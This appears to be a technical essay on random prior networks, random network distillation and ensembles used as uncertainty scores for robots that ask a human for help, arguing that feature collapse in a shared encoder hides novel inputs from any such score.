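# Feature collapse and irrelevant novelty in uncertainty estimates built on random prior networks

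## Random priors, learned features and the decision to ask a human

A random prior network is a neural network whose weights are chosen at random and never trained. To estimate uncertainty, a second network is trained to cancel or copy the random one on the training data. The second network has no such training elsewhere, so the mismatch between the two tends to be small on familiar inputs and large on unfamiliar ones. Two methods from 2018 use this idea. Random prior functions add a fixed random network to each member of an ensemble (a set of networks that learn the same task), so that the members disagree where the data do not force them to agree. Random network distillation (RND) trains a network to copy a fixed random one on familiar data and uses the copying error as a novelty score. Both methods were first used to steer game-playing agents towards places they had not yet visited. Roboticists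 have since used them for nearly the opposite purpose, to make a machine stop and hand over to a person.

Suppose a robot arm clears a table using a policy, a network that turns camera images and joint positions into movements. It learned this policy from a few hundred demonstrations in which a person showed it how to lift an empty mug and set it in a rack. The robot works alone, but at every step it computes an uncertainty score, and it stops and calls an operator when the score passes a threshold. A red tablecloth would change most of the image but not the right movement. If somebody left a mug full of hot tea, hardly any pixels would change, but the learned movement would pour the tea over the table. The score should therefore be low for the tablecloth and high for the tea.

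### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and more data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the process itself and remains however much data we collect. After tossing a coin a thousand times, a person has almost no epistemic uncertainty about the probability of heads but still cannot predict the next toss.

*Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty in robots. Epistemic uncertainty concerns which actions the demonstrations imply in a given situation. Aleatoric uncertainty can come from people doing the same job in different but equally good ways, or from contact between gripper and object that varies from one attempt to the next. Suppose half the demonstrators took the mug by the handle and half by the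 rim. The policy's proposed movements will then vary widely even for a very ordinary mug, and calling the operator would teach the robot nothing.

The raw variance of the proposed actions is therefore the wrong score, because it mixes the two kinds. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) splits it in the standard way. For an action $a$, an input $x$, training data $D$ and network weights $\theta$,

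$$\operatorname{Var}(a\mid x,D)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\operatorname{Var}(a\mid x,\theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_{\theta}\big[\mathbb{E}(a\mid x,\theta)\big]}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

where $\theta$ ranges over the posterior distribution, that is, over all weights in proportion to how plausible the data make them. The aleatoric term is the average spread of a single network's own actions. The epistemic term measures how far the average actions of different plausible networks lie from one another. Nobody can compute the posterior of a large network exactly, so in practice an ensemble of $K$ networks stands in for it. That substitution is only as good as the variety among the $K$ members.

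### Why ensemble members can agree where there are no data

The usual method, called a deep ensemble, trains several networks on the same data from different random starting weights. The hope is that they will agree on that data and disagree elsewhere, but training does not ensure that they disagree.

Different starting points don't guarantee a diverse ensemble, and linear regression is the clearest counterexample. *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues, 2022) points out that the loss function in linear regression is strictly convex, so every member reaches the same minimum wherever it started. The ensemble is then $K$ copies of one model, and its uncertainty estimate is zero everywhere, even far from the data. Neural network loss functions are generally not convex, and in the paper's classification experiments a plain ensemble did improve on a single network.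 Adding random priors and perturbed data improved it further.

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018), which introduced priors of this kind for deep ensembles, gives a small neural example in its appendix. The data are eleven points on a line, ten with target zero and the last with a positive target, and each network has two hidden layers of 20 units. When the ensemble members differ only in their starting weights, they show almost no uncertainty anywhere. Resampling the data separately for each member (the statistical bootstrap) makes their predictions vary widely to the right of the one non-zero point, but has no effect to the left, where every resample contains only zeros. A referee whose report NIPS (2018) published alongside the paper doubted that the zeros were the cause and suspected that any run of equal targets would give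 the same flat extrapolation. If so, a robot whose demonstrations all end with the same grip force may have an ensemble whose members all predict that force for a wine glass.

More recent work has found the same agreement in larger models. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that in graph neural networks, which process data arranged as nodes and links, ensemble members with quite different weights compute nearly the same function. When the input distribution shifted and errors grew, the ensemble's gain in log-likelihood (a measure of how well predicted probabilities match outcomes) stayed below 3%. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) reports that when each member is itself an ensemble, members disagree less, even far from the training data, and that wide single networks show a similar pattern.

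### The random prior algorithm

The remedy of Osband and colleagues is to build the disagreement in from the start and let the data remove it. For each member $k = 1, \dots, K$:

1. Perturb the data. Make a private copy $D_k$ of the training set, either by adding Gaussian noise to the targets or by bootstrap resampling.
2. Draw a prior function $p_k$, in their experiments a network with random weights, and freeze it for good.
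3. Give a second network $f_k$ its own random starting weights and train it so that the sum $f_k + p_k$ fits $D_k$. Only the weights of $f_k$ change.
4. Keep the sum $q_k = f_k + p_k$ as the member's prediction.

The uncertainty at an input $x$ is then the spread across members, for instance the sample variance

$$u(x)=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(q_k(x)-\bar q(x)\big)^2,$$

with $\bar q(x)$ the members' mean.

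Suppose an ensemble has two members, whose priors output 3 and −2 at a training input with target 1. Training drives the trainable networks to −2 and 3, so both sums equal 1 and the spread vanishes. At an input unlike any in the data, the priors might output 0.5 and 4. The trainable networks have not been trained to offset the priors there, so the sums differ unless the networks happen to generalise in a way that cancels the difference between the priors.

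The procedure is exact in one case, where the model is linear with Gaussian noise, $y_i = \theta^\top x_i + \varepsilon_i$ with noise variance $\sigma^2$, and the prior belief about $\theta$ is Gaussian with variance $\lambda$ in every direction. Each member is then an exact sample from the Bayesian posterior if fresh noise of variance $\sigma^2$ is added to its targets, its prior function's weights are drawn from the prior belief, and its additive term is fitted with a squared penalty on the weights scaled by $\sigma^2/\lambda$. The referee noted that this also explains why the prior must stay frozen throughout training, since each member uses one draw from the prior to produce one draw from the posterior.

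The posterior covariance in this linear case is worth having in view:

$$\operatorname{Cov}[\theta\mid D]=\Big(\tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}X^\top X+\tfrac{1}{\lambda}I\Big)^{-1},$$

where the rows of $X$ are the training inputs. In a direction along which no training input has any component, the variance keeps its prior value $\lambda$. Data shrink it in the directions they cover. The targets $y$ do not appear in the formula at all, so the spread depends only on where the inputs lie.

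The guarantee does not hold for neural networks, and Osband and colleagues call the linear result a sanity check. Dwaracherla and colleagues found that perturbing the data brings no significant benefit when the signal-to-noise ratio is the same across inputs and the priors are well tuned, but a clear benefit when the ratio varies. The form of the prior matters a good deal. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) fitted ten-member ensembles to a synthetic one-dimensional problem with gaps between clusters of data. A plain ensemble lost its uncertainty in the gaps. So did an ensemble with the usual random network as prior, because that network was close to a straight line over the whole range and the trainable part could extrapolate it. With a prior made of random cosine waves, the ensemble kept an uncertainty that grew with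 distance from the data. This prior requires choosing a length scale for the waves, and they recommend it where straight-line distance between inputs is a meaningful measure of similarity, which is seldom true of camera images compared pixel by pixel.

Osband and colleagues used the ensemble for exploration and did not treat its spread as an alarm. Their agent picked one member at random for each episode and followed it, which led it to places where some member expected a reward. *Ensemble Quantile Networks* (2021) applied the same ensemble to safety in automated driving, where a predefined backup policy takes control when the sample variance across members exceeds a threshold. A car or robot arm that underestimates the novelty of a situation carries on as if nothing had changed, which is more serious than the time an explorer wastes when it overestimates novelty.

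### Random network distillation

An ensemble multiplies the cost of training and of every decision. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, get a novelty score from two networks. A target network $g$ has random weights and stays fixed. A predictor $\hat g_\theta$ learns to reproduce its outputs on the data seen so far, by minimising

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\big\|\hat g_\theta(x)-g(x)\big\|^2 .$$

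The score for a new input is the same squared error, $\|\hat g_\theta(x)-g(x)\|^2$. To test the idea, they trained predictors on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros with a varying number of examples of one other digit, and measured the error on unseen images of that other digit. The error fell steadily as the number of training examples of that digit rose. Ordinary gradient descent did not generalise as far as a perfect learner, which would copy the target on every possible input, so that nothing would ever look new.

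Burda and colleagues list four sources of prediction error:

1. *Amount of training data.* The predictor has seen few similar examples. This is epistemic uncertainty.
2. *Stochasticity.* The quantity to predict is random, which is aleatoric uncertainty.
3. *Model misspecification.* The input lacks necessary information, or the predictor cannot express the target function.
4. *Learning dynamics.* A good predictor exists, but the optimiser fails to find it.

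Prediction error is a useful sign of novelty only when it comes from a lack of data. Earlier exploration methods predicted the next observation, so an agent rewarded for prediction error could stay indefinitely in front of a television showing static, where prediction always fails. A fixed target network avoids error from stochasticity because it is a deterministic function of the input, and the designer can avoid misspecification by choosing a target that the predictor is able to represent. Poor optimisation can still cause error, which in the table-clearing robot would appear as a high score for an ordinary mug. Input scale also matters. The target's frozen weights cannot adapt to the data, so without normalised inputs its outputs may hardly vary and thus carry little information about the input. Burda and colleagues standardise each input dimension and clip it to the range from −5 to 5.

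Burda and colleagues use random prior functions to interpret the copying error as a measure of uncertainty. If every target $y_i$ in the ensemble algorithm is zero, each trainable network $f_k$ must learn to copy $-p_k$ so that $f_k + p_k$ vanishes on the data. This is distillation with the sign reversed. If each output coordinate of the RND pair counts as one ensemble member, the mean squared error over coordinates estimates the ensemble's variance. On this reading, RND quantifies uncertainty about predicting the constant zero. The argument relies on treating coordinates that share most of their weights as separate members, on assuming that the ensemble is unbiased, and on the analogy with the linear case. In the linear case, setting the targets to zero does not change the posterior covariance, which does not depend on them. For a robot, using zero targets means that the score contains no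 information about mugs or grips unless that information enters through the input.

Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, replaced the analogy with a theorem for infinitely wide networks. If the predictor, target and ensemble members share one architecture, half the mean squared RND error over $K$ outputs has the same distribution as the sample variance of a deep ensemble of $K+1$ networks. This is consistent with the linear example, in which ensemble variance was zero, because a very wide network can fit the data in infinitely many ways and keeps part of its random starting function away from the data after training. Ensemble variance still differs from the Bayesian posterior variance, and to obtain the posterior variance from RND they had to construct a special target from the predictor's own initial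 gradients. In their simulations, the gap between RND error and ensemble variance shrank as the networks grew wider.

In the infinite-width limit, hidden layers do not learn features, and Zanger and colleagues leave the finite networks that do learn them as an open question. That question matters here because learned features make a robot's vision system useful.

### Encoders and features

An encoder is the trained part of a network that turns an input $x$ into a vector $\phi(x)$, whose entries are called features. In the table-clearing robot, the encoder compresses roughly a hundred thousand pixels into perhaps a few hundred numbers, and the remaining layers compute a movement from them. Training leads the encoder to keep information that helps reproduce the demonstrated movements.

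The prior functions of 2018 read the raw input. Osband and colleagues define $p_k$ as a function on the input space itself, although in their largest experiment, the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the ensemble shared one convolutional network to save computation. Burda and colleagues likewise gave their target network the game screen. Many later systems place the random network behind a trained encoder, so that it computes $p_k(\phi(x))$ where it used to compute $p_k(x)$:

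- *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) adds a small network, the epinet, to a large pretrained one. The epinet contains a fixed random prior and reads the large network's features, for example its last hidden layer. For the ImageNet photographs, the prior also included several small random convolutional networks that read the image directly.
- *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) tests epinets with frozen priors on the 768 features that an image-recognition transformer produces just before its output layer.
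- Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, run RND on robots and put the policy's own frozen encoder in front of both target and predictor.

Random networks are placed on learned features partly because this saves computation. The large network computes its features anyway, and a small random network on top adds little work; the epinet needs only one pass through the base model for any number of samples. Römer and colleagues also argue that anomalies in the features indicate failure better than anomalies in raw observations do, and that with a ready-made encoder the predictor can learn from a small set of successful runs.

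The move also assumes that the encoder keeps the relevant differences between inputs, since a random network behind it can respond only to differences the encoder has kept. Keller and colleagues compute their score, a Gaussian-process variance (a close relative of the linear formula above), on a robot policy's features. They acknowledge that their method presupposes features that separate unfamiliar observations from familiar ones, and that they did nothing in training to enforce this. All the demonstration mugs were empty, so nothing in training required the encoder to register what is inside a mug. It may give the mug of tea almost the same features as an empty one, a failure known as feature collapse.

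### The help trigger and its two errors

A help trigger is the rule that hands a decision to a human when an uncertainty score exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{act alone if } u(x)\le\tau,\qquad \text{ask if } u(x)>\tau .$$

*Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation* (Biré, Kobanda and colleagues, 2024) builds a complete system around such a rule and tests it on a simulated running robot and two video games, one of them a car race. The learned policy acts until the RND error on the current state exceeds the threshold. The expert then takes over and keeps control until the error has stayed below the threshold for a set number of consecutive steps, which prevents many very short interventions. Afterwards both the policy and the RND predictor train on what the expert did, so the error is lower the next time the same situation occurs, as it should be for a measure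 of epistemic uncertainty. Biré and colleagues explicitly assume that the agent needs an expert only in states that its training data represent poorly.

The rule can fail in two ways. In missed novelty, the robot doesn't ask for help when it needs it, as when it lifts the full mug with a low score. In a false alarm, it asks for help it doesn't need, as with the red tablecloth. False alarms often come from nuisance novelty, a change that doesn't affect the right action. Whether help is needed depends on the helper as well as the robot. Keller and colleagues substitute a stronger policy for the human and measure how much handing over to it improves success. A request gains nothing if the robot would have succeeded anyway or if the helper fails too, however unfamiliar the scene.

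Osband and colleagues described both mismatches in 2018, when they criticised exploration methods that only count how often an agent has visited similar states. A state can look new even though the agent should know exactly what to do there, and the agent may need to reconsider the best action in a state that differs only slightly from a common one.

Keller and colleagues have now shown both on a simulated robot by altering the inputs of a policy for household tasks in controlled ways. One of their scores detected some alterations almost perfectly. Some of these lowered the success rate by less than 20 percentage points, while others caused complete failure. Scene changes that the score detected only moderately well lowered the success rate by about 40 points. When they shifted the position reported by the robot's sensors, the scores computed on features of the whole observation missed the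 shift or detected it only in part. A separate score, computed on the sensor values before the network mixed them with images and words, detected it every time. These results come from one small policy on ten simulated tasks, with alterations that the experimenters picked, so they don't establish general rates. They do show that detection can be strong when the robot needs little help and weaker when it needs more.

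Römer and colleagues respond by raising an alarm only when two scores are both high: the RND error on the features and the entropy of the policy's proposed actions, which measures how scattered those actions are. This suppresses alarms over new scenes in which the policy is confident. It cannot detect novelty that the features have lost, because the RND error then stays low and one low score is enough to prevent an alarm.

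Changing the threshold $\tau$ can't fix a bad score, because it doesn't change how the score ranks two inputs. Lowering $\tau$ only reduces missed novelties at the expense of more false alarms. If the tablecloth scores higher than the tea, every threshold that stops the robot for the tea also stops it for the tablecloth. A random prior on raw pixels is likely to rank them this way. A random prior on learned features may give the tablecloth a suitably low score, but it may also give the tea a low score if the encoder has discarded what is new about both. Whether a single estimate can avoid both stopping for the tablecloth and missing the tea depends on the prior's input and on what information the encoder has kept.

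## How a collapsed feature hides a novel input from every random prior

Suppose that the table-clearing robot's encoder has discarded everything about the inside of a mug. A camera image of a mug full of tea, $x^*$, then has exactly the same features as some demonstration image $x_i$ of an empty mug in the same position:

$$\phi(x^*)=\phi(x_i).$$

This is an exact case of feature collapse, so an ensemble that takes only these features as input cannot be more uncertain about the tea than about the empty mug, regardless of how many members it has or which priors its designer picks.

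### Why the two scores must be equal

Let all $K$ members share the encoder, and let both the trainable network $f_k$ and the prior $p_k$ read its output. The designer may also multiply the prior by a scale factor $\beta$. Member $k$ then predicts

$$q_k(x)=f_k(\phi(x))+\beta\,p_k(\phi(x))=h_k(\phi(x)),$$

where $h_k$ is shorthand for the sum. For every $k$,

$$q_k(x^*)=h_k(\phi(x^*))=h_k(\phi(x_i))=q_k(x_i).$$

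The $K$ predictions for the tea are identical to those for the empty mug, so their sample variances are equal and $u(x^*)=u(x_i)$. This holds for any $K$, $\beta$ or network architecture, so adding ensemble members doesn't help. Training has brought the members' predictions at $x_i$ close together, so $u(x_i)$ is low, and therefore so is $u(x^*)$. Any threshold that stops the robot for the tea also stops it for an empty mug from its own demonstrations.

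RND behaves in the same way when the target $g$ and the predictor $\hat g_\theta$ both read the features:

$$\big\|\hat g_\theta(\phi(x^*))-g(\phi(x^*))\big\|^2=\big\|\hat g_\theta(\phi(x_i))-g(\phi(x_i))\big\|^2 .$$

The predictor has learned to match the target's output at this feature vector, so it also matches the target on a new image that maps to the same vector.

Neither proof uses randomness, so the same reasoning applies to any score that is a function of $\phi(x)$ alone, including a Gaussian-process variance on the features, the distance to the nearest training feature and the entropy of the policy's proposed actions. Combining several such scores doesn't distinguish the two inputs either, because each score has the same value at both.

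A correction doesn't help either if the encoder stays frozen. Suppose an operator steps in and sets the tea aside upright, and the robot then trains its later layers on that example. The same feature vector now has two targets, one to pick the mug up and tip it into the rack and the other to keep it level. In the later layers' training data, this is indistinguishable from two demonstrators disagreeing, which is aleatoric uncertainty. A hundred more examples with tea would not resolve the conflict until somebody retrained the encoder.

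### When the features are close but not identical

Encoders seldom map two different images to exactly the same vector. More often the two feature vectors lie a short distance $\delta=\|\phi(x^*)-\phi(x_i)\|$ apart, and the scores can then differ only slightly, by an amount that depends on how steep the later layers are. A function has Lipschitz constant $\ell$ if its output never changes by more than $\ell$ times the change in its input. Suppose every $h_k$ outputs a single number and has Lipschitz constant $\ell$.

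The standard deviation $s(x)=\sqrt{u(x)}$ is the length of the vector of deviations $(q_1-\bar q,\dots,q_K-\bar q)$ divided by $\sqrt{K-1}$. Moving from $x_i$ to $x^*$ changes each prediction by at most $\ell\delta$, so it changes the vector of $K$ predictions by at most $\sqrt{K}\,\ell\delta$. Subtracting the mean cannot lengthen that change, and the triangle inequality gives

$$|s(x^*)-s(x_i)|\le\sqrt{\tfrac{K}{K-1}}\;\ell\,\delta .$$

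With ten members, $\ell=4$ and $\delta=0.01$, the right-hand side is about 0.042. If the members' standard deviation is 0.05 at the empty mug, it is at most 0.092 at the tea. For RND, the unsquared copying error changes by at most $\ell_r\delta$, where $\ell_r$ is the Lipschitz constant of the difference $\hat g_\theta-g$.

The prior's scale $\beta$ made no difference under exact collapse, but it matters here. A larger $\beta$ can make each $h_k$ steeper, which allows a larger gap. It also tends to raise the spread at other unfamiliar inputs, such as the red tablecloth, so it may not improve the ranking.

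The bound ensures that inputs with nearby features get similar scores, but it does not guarantee a high score for an input whose features are far from all the training data. It is also too loose to be useful if the later layers are very steep.

### Where the proof does not apply

Both arguments assume that all members share one encoder and receive information about the input only through it. If each member has its own encoder $\phi_k$, the members can disagree about the tea if at least one encoder keeps it distinct, or if different encoders merge it with different training images whose targets differ. The equality returns only when every encoder merges $x^*$ with the same $x_i$. Separate encoders are still a weak safeguard, because they all learn from the same demonstrations with empty mugs.

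The proof also fails if the prior reads the raw input. The trainable parts then take the same value at both images and drop out of the comparison:

$$q_k(x^*)-q_k(x_i)=\beta\,\big[p_k(x^*)-p_k(x_i)\big].$$

Each member's prediction shifts by a different random amount, and the spread can rise. It can rise just as well for the tablecloth.

### An example with two coordinates

The linear model, in which random priors give the exact Bayesian answer, shows how large the effect can be. Take ten training inputs, each at $(1,0)$ or $(-1,0)$, with noise variance $\sigma^2=0.1$ and prior variance $\lambda=1$ for each of the two weights. Since the second coordinate is always zero, the posterior covariance is

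$$\operatorname{Cov}[\theta\mid D]=\begin{pmatrix}\frac{10}{0.1}+1&0\\[2pt]0&1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}\frac{1}{101}&0\\[2pt]0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The variance of the prediction at an input $x$, excluding the noise in any new measurement, is $x^\top\operatorname{Cov}[\theta\mid D]\,x$. For a model that uses both coordinates, the variance at the new input $(1,5)$ is $1/101+25\approx 25.01$. If an encoder passes on only the first coordinate, $\phi(x)=x_1$, the new input has the same feature as the training inputs at $(1,0)$, and the variance is $1/101\approx 0.0099$. A trigger that requests help when the variance exceeds 1 would therefore activate for the model that uses both coordinates but not for the one with the encoder.

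An encoder that shrinks the second coordinate to a hundredth of its size nearly collapses it. The table compares the three models at the original prior variance and at one a hundred times larger.

| What the model reads | Variance at (1, 5), prior variance 1 | Variance at (1, 5), prior variance 100 |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate only | 0.0099 | 0.0100 |
| First coordinate, and second shrunk a hundredfold | 0.0124 | 0.26 |
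| Both coordinates | 25.01 | 2,500.01 |

A stronger prior barely changes the fully collapsed model's score. It raises the near-collapsed model's score about 21-fold, compared with about 100-fold for the model that uses both coordinates in full.

The ten data points are not enough to determine which variance is right. The second coordinate was zero in all of them, so any slope along it fits them equally well. If the coordinate records how red the tablecloth is, the true slope is zero and the score of 25.01 is a false alarm. If it records how full the mug is, the score of 0.0099 is a missed novelty. Deciding between them requires either a designer's judgement that colour does not matter and tea does, or new demonstrations in which the coordinate varies.

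*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* presents it as an advantage that an agent's uncertainty generalises over features relevant to the task, "rather than pixels or noise". This is sensible for an agent exploring a game, because it doesn't have to investigate every irrelevant visual change. It is dangerous for a robot holding a hot drink, because the features that were relevant in the training data may not include the ones that matter now.

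### Why training produces collapse

A network that learns to predict labels or movements gains nothing by keeping information that doesn't improve those predictions. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) write that it may do better on its training distribution by discarding much of the input, because a few correlations that happen to hold there are enough. Features learned this way can fail to reflect a shift in the inputs. Postels and colleagues conclude that collapse makes it impossible to detect out-of-distribution inputs from the later layers.

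The linear example separates two ways this can happen. The second coordinate was always zero. For a prediction $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, the gradient of the squared error with respect to $w_2$ is proportional to $x_2$, so the data never change $w_2$ from its random starting value, and the model may remain sensitive to that coordinate by accident. If training also includes weight decay, the common penalty on large weights, $w_2$ shrinks towards zero. The tea is like this coordinate, since no demonstration contained any tea.

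Training puts stronger pressure on the encoder to discard a feature that varied in the training data but had no bearing on the target. If the demonstrations used tablecloths of many colours, any dependence on colour would add error, and training would remove it. The designer wants the encoder to ignore tablecloth colour, but it may do so by a rule that also discards other information. For example, if it keeps only the outlines of objects, it can't distinguish a full mug from an empty one, because both have the same outline.

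Depth makes the loss permanent. Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations*, describe the ability to ignore irrelevant features as one of the strengths of such networks and also as the source of collapse. Each layer of a network without internal randomness is a function of the layer before it, so the entropy of its activations, a measure of the information they carry, can stay level or fall but never rise:

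$$H(x)\ge H(z_0)\ge H(z_1)\ge\cdots$$

Here $z_0, z_1,\dots$ are the activations of successive layers. Once one layer has mapped two inputs to the same vector, no later layer can tell them apart. Researchers estimated how densely the training data filled each layer's activation space, then scored new inputs by how improbable their activations were. Scores from early layers were more likely to flag new data as out-of-distribution than scores from late layers, which behaved more like deep ensembles.

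#### An objective that rewards collapse

Some training objectives reward the encoder for merging inputs, rather than merely allowing it to. The clearest case is deep kernel learning, which places a Gaussian process on the features of a trained encoder. A Gaussian process is a model that estimates uncertainty from how similar a new input is to the training inputs, so it needs features that preserve meaningful similarities and differences. van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, investigated why deep kernel learning often estimates uncertainty badly.

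Let $G$ be the matrix of similarities between the features of the $N$ training inputs, with 1 for identical features and values near 0 for distant ones. Write $C=G+\eta I$, where $\eta$ is the ratio of noise to signal, and let $\sigma_f^2$ be the overall scale of the signal. Up to a constant, training maximises

$$\log p(y)=-\tfrac12\log\big|\sigma_f^2\,C\big|-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma_f^2}\,y^\top C^{-1}y .$$

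The last term measures how well the model fits the targets. When $\sigma_f^2$ has its best value, this term equals $-N/2$ regardless of the encoder. That leaves the log-determinant, which is meant to penalise complex functions. A determinant falls towards zero when two rows of the matrix become equal, which happens here when two inputs share the same features and the noise is negligible. The inputs are fixed in an ordinary Gaussian process, but here the encoder can move them closer together and raise the objective without limit as $\eta$ goes to zero. In practice, the network's limited capacity keeps the value finite.

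Consider two training inputs, with $\eta=0.01$ and $\sigma_f^2$ set to its best value in each case. If both targets are 1, moving the features from far apart to identical raises the log-likelihood by about 2.65. If the targets are 1 and −1, the same move lowers it by about 2.65, because $\sigma_f^2$ has to become much larger to fit two different values at one point. The objective therefore favours merging inputs whose targets agree, such as empty mugs that a demonstrator lifted in the same way.

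The proof shows that the objective draws training inputs together, but the matrix $G$ contains no novel inputs, which matter most for a help trigger. Nothing in the formula rewards the encoder for placing the tea among the empty mugs. It is plausible that a strongly compressed feature space also maps novel inputs close to training inputs, but the evidence for this is experimental.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues illustrated feature collapse with a classifier trained on two round clusters of points in the plane, one per class, each drawn from a Gaussian distribution. They then passed a grid of unrelated points through the encoder and marked one point, far from both clusters, with a star. The unconstrained encoder flattened the plane almost to a single line. This does not reduce accuracy, because one number is enough to separate two classes, but it put the star on top of the training data of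 one class. An encoder constrained to preserve distances kept the star apart from the training data.

They found the same effect in photographs. They trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, and tested whether the model was more uncertain about pictures of house numbers. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen house-number picture gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5. One unconstrained deep kernel model scored 0.498 while classifying 93.6% of the familiar pictures correctly. Another scored 0.876 with nearly the same accuracy. High accuracy on familiar data therefore did not show that the features had kept the information needed to estimate uncertainty.

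The objective was probably not the only cause. Both models used an older encoder without shortcut connections between layers. An ordinary classifier with these connections, trained without any constraint on distances, reached 0.932 on the same pictures when the entropy of its class probabilities was used as the score. Training a classifier therefore does not necessarily cause collapse as severe as 0.498.

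### An agent that asks for help but misses the coin

Among published experiments with a help trigger, the closest match to the tea mug is a coin in the video game CoinRun. An agent starts at the left of a level and earns a reward of 10 for reaching the coin past obstacles and enemies. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall, and then moved it to random places. The agents could still jump and dodge well, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level, which had replaced the coin as their goal.

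Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let such an agent ask for help. The expert was a second agent, which they trained on levels with moved coins. At each time step, a help trigger determined which of the two agents chose the action. They ran every trigger on 1,000 levels at many thresholds, so they could compare triggers at the same rate of help requests.

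Five of the triggers used the agent's own action probabilities, such as their entropy or the probability of the most likely action. All five beat acting without help, and none was clearly better than the others. But they mostly triggered requests for help at the far right wall, after the agent had already passed the coin, and rarely when the coin came into view. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent notices at the wall that no coin is there. Possibly, the requests have a simpler explanation: training episodes ended when the agent touched the coin, so it never had to choose an action while standing against the wall, and that situation would be unfamiliar even to a network with no trace of the coin in its features.

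Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns to map familiar observations into a small sphere and scores new ones by their distance from its centre. A version using the raw image barely improved on the action probabilities, perhaps because a coin covers so few pixels. A version using the agent's penultimate layer did better and triggered requests for help throughout the level, but they found no correlation between these requests and the appearance of the coin. Requesting help at random with a fixed probability worked about as well as the two detectors and clearly better than the action probabilities. Random requests come early enough for the expert to steer the agent towards the coin, whatever the features contain.

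None of these triggers contained a random prior, but the equality proved above still applies to the action probabilities and the feature-based detector, since both are functions of the penultimate layer. If that layer does not encode the coin, a scene with a coin in mid-level has the same features as that scene without one, and the training levels were full of scenes without one. A random prior on the same layer would also fail to distinguish the two scenes.

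#### Whether the features contain the coin

To find out how well a trigger could do with each kind of input, Trinh and colleagues trained two more on the test levels, using reward as the training signal. This would be unrealistic in deployment. The trigger given raw images called the expert in 11.4% of time steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The trigger given the agent's features called the expert in 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent. It tended to do so near ledges, where the coin often lay in the training data for these triggers. Both triggers earned far more reward than any of the earlier ones, and more than the expert playing alone.

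They infer from this that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. The evidence doesn't support so strong a claim, because asking near ledges worked very well, and a trigger trained for reward would have gained little from using the coin's position even if the internal state encoded it. Training a small classifier to predict from the penultimate layer whether the coin is present would test the claim directly.

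An agent can also ignore an object that its network registers. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) studied an agent trained to reach cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes still went to the corner, even though several channels in its network tracked the cheese's location. Ignoring an object therefore doesn't prove that the information is missing from the agent's features, since it may be missing only from the layer that a trigger reads.

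An earlier layer could matter in CoinRun as well. *Understanding RL Vision* examined another CoinRun agent, trained on ordinary levels, and found a feature for coins in the third of its five convolutional layers. That feature may depend on the coin's usual surroundings. The agent's estimated chance of finishing the level once jumped from 95% to 98% for a single time step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, had registered as a coin. This is a small-scale collapse, in which an unfamiliar pattern received the features of a familiar object. Conversely, a coin in the open may fail to register as a coin.

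The features the encoder keeps also depend on how varied its training was. When *Understanding RL Vision* restricted training to 100 fixed levels, the features behind the agent's estimates concentrated on irrelevant background objects, and the agent completed fewer than two thirds of new levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, agents became less likely to run past the coin as the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin increased. Including some full mugs in the demonstrations might likewise make the robot's encoder register tea, but it would not help with other things the demonstrations left out.

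#### A wider test

Members of the same group later compared help triggers in 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and simulated robot arms (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*). They again trained some triggers directly on the test tasks and varied their input. In 15 of the 19 environments, triggers that received the raw observation generally did better than those given only the agent's hidden features or action probabilities. The advantage was smaller where the observations were highly structured and the agent's features already described them well. The researchers conclude that an agent trained only to act alone does not learn uncertainty information that is helpful and easy to extract.

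The result is consistent with feature collapse but does not prove it. The hidden features may contain the relevant information in a form that a small trigger network fails to use, and a trigger that receives the raw image can also learn things about the task unrelated to novelty. The 19 environments included CoinRun, but its test levels differed from the training levels in difficulty, so the benchmark did not repeat the experiment with the moved coin.

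Triggers that had no access to the test tasks performed worse, whatever input they used. No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments, and asking for help at random was again one of the strong methods. Triggers built on action probabilities clearly beat Deep SVDD in 10 environments, even though Danesh and colleagues also tried Deep SVDD on raw observations. Access to the raw input removes the obstacle described in the proof, but the trigger still has to identify the few changes in that input that warrant asking for help.

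## Choosing what the random prior reads

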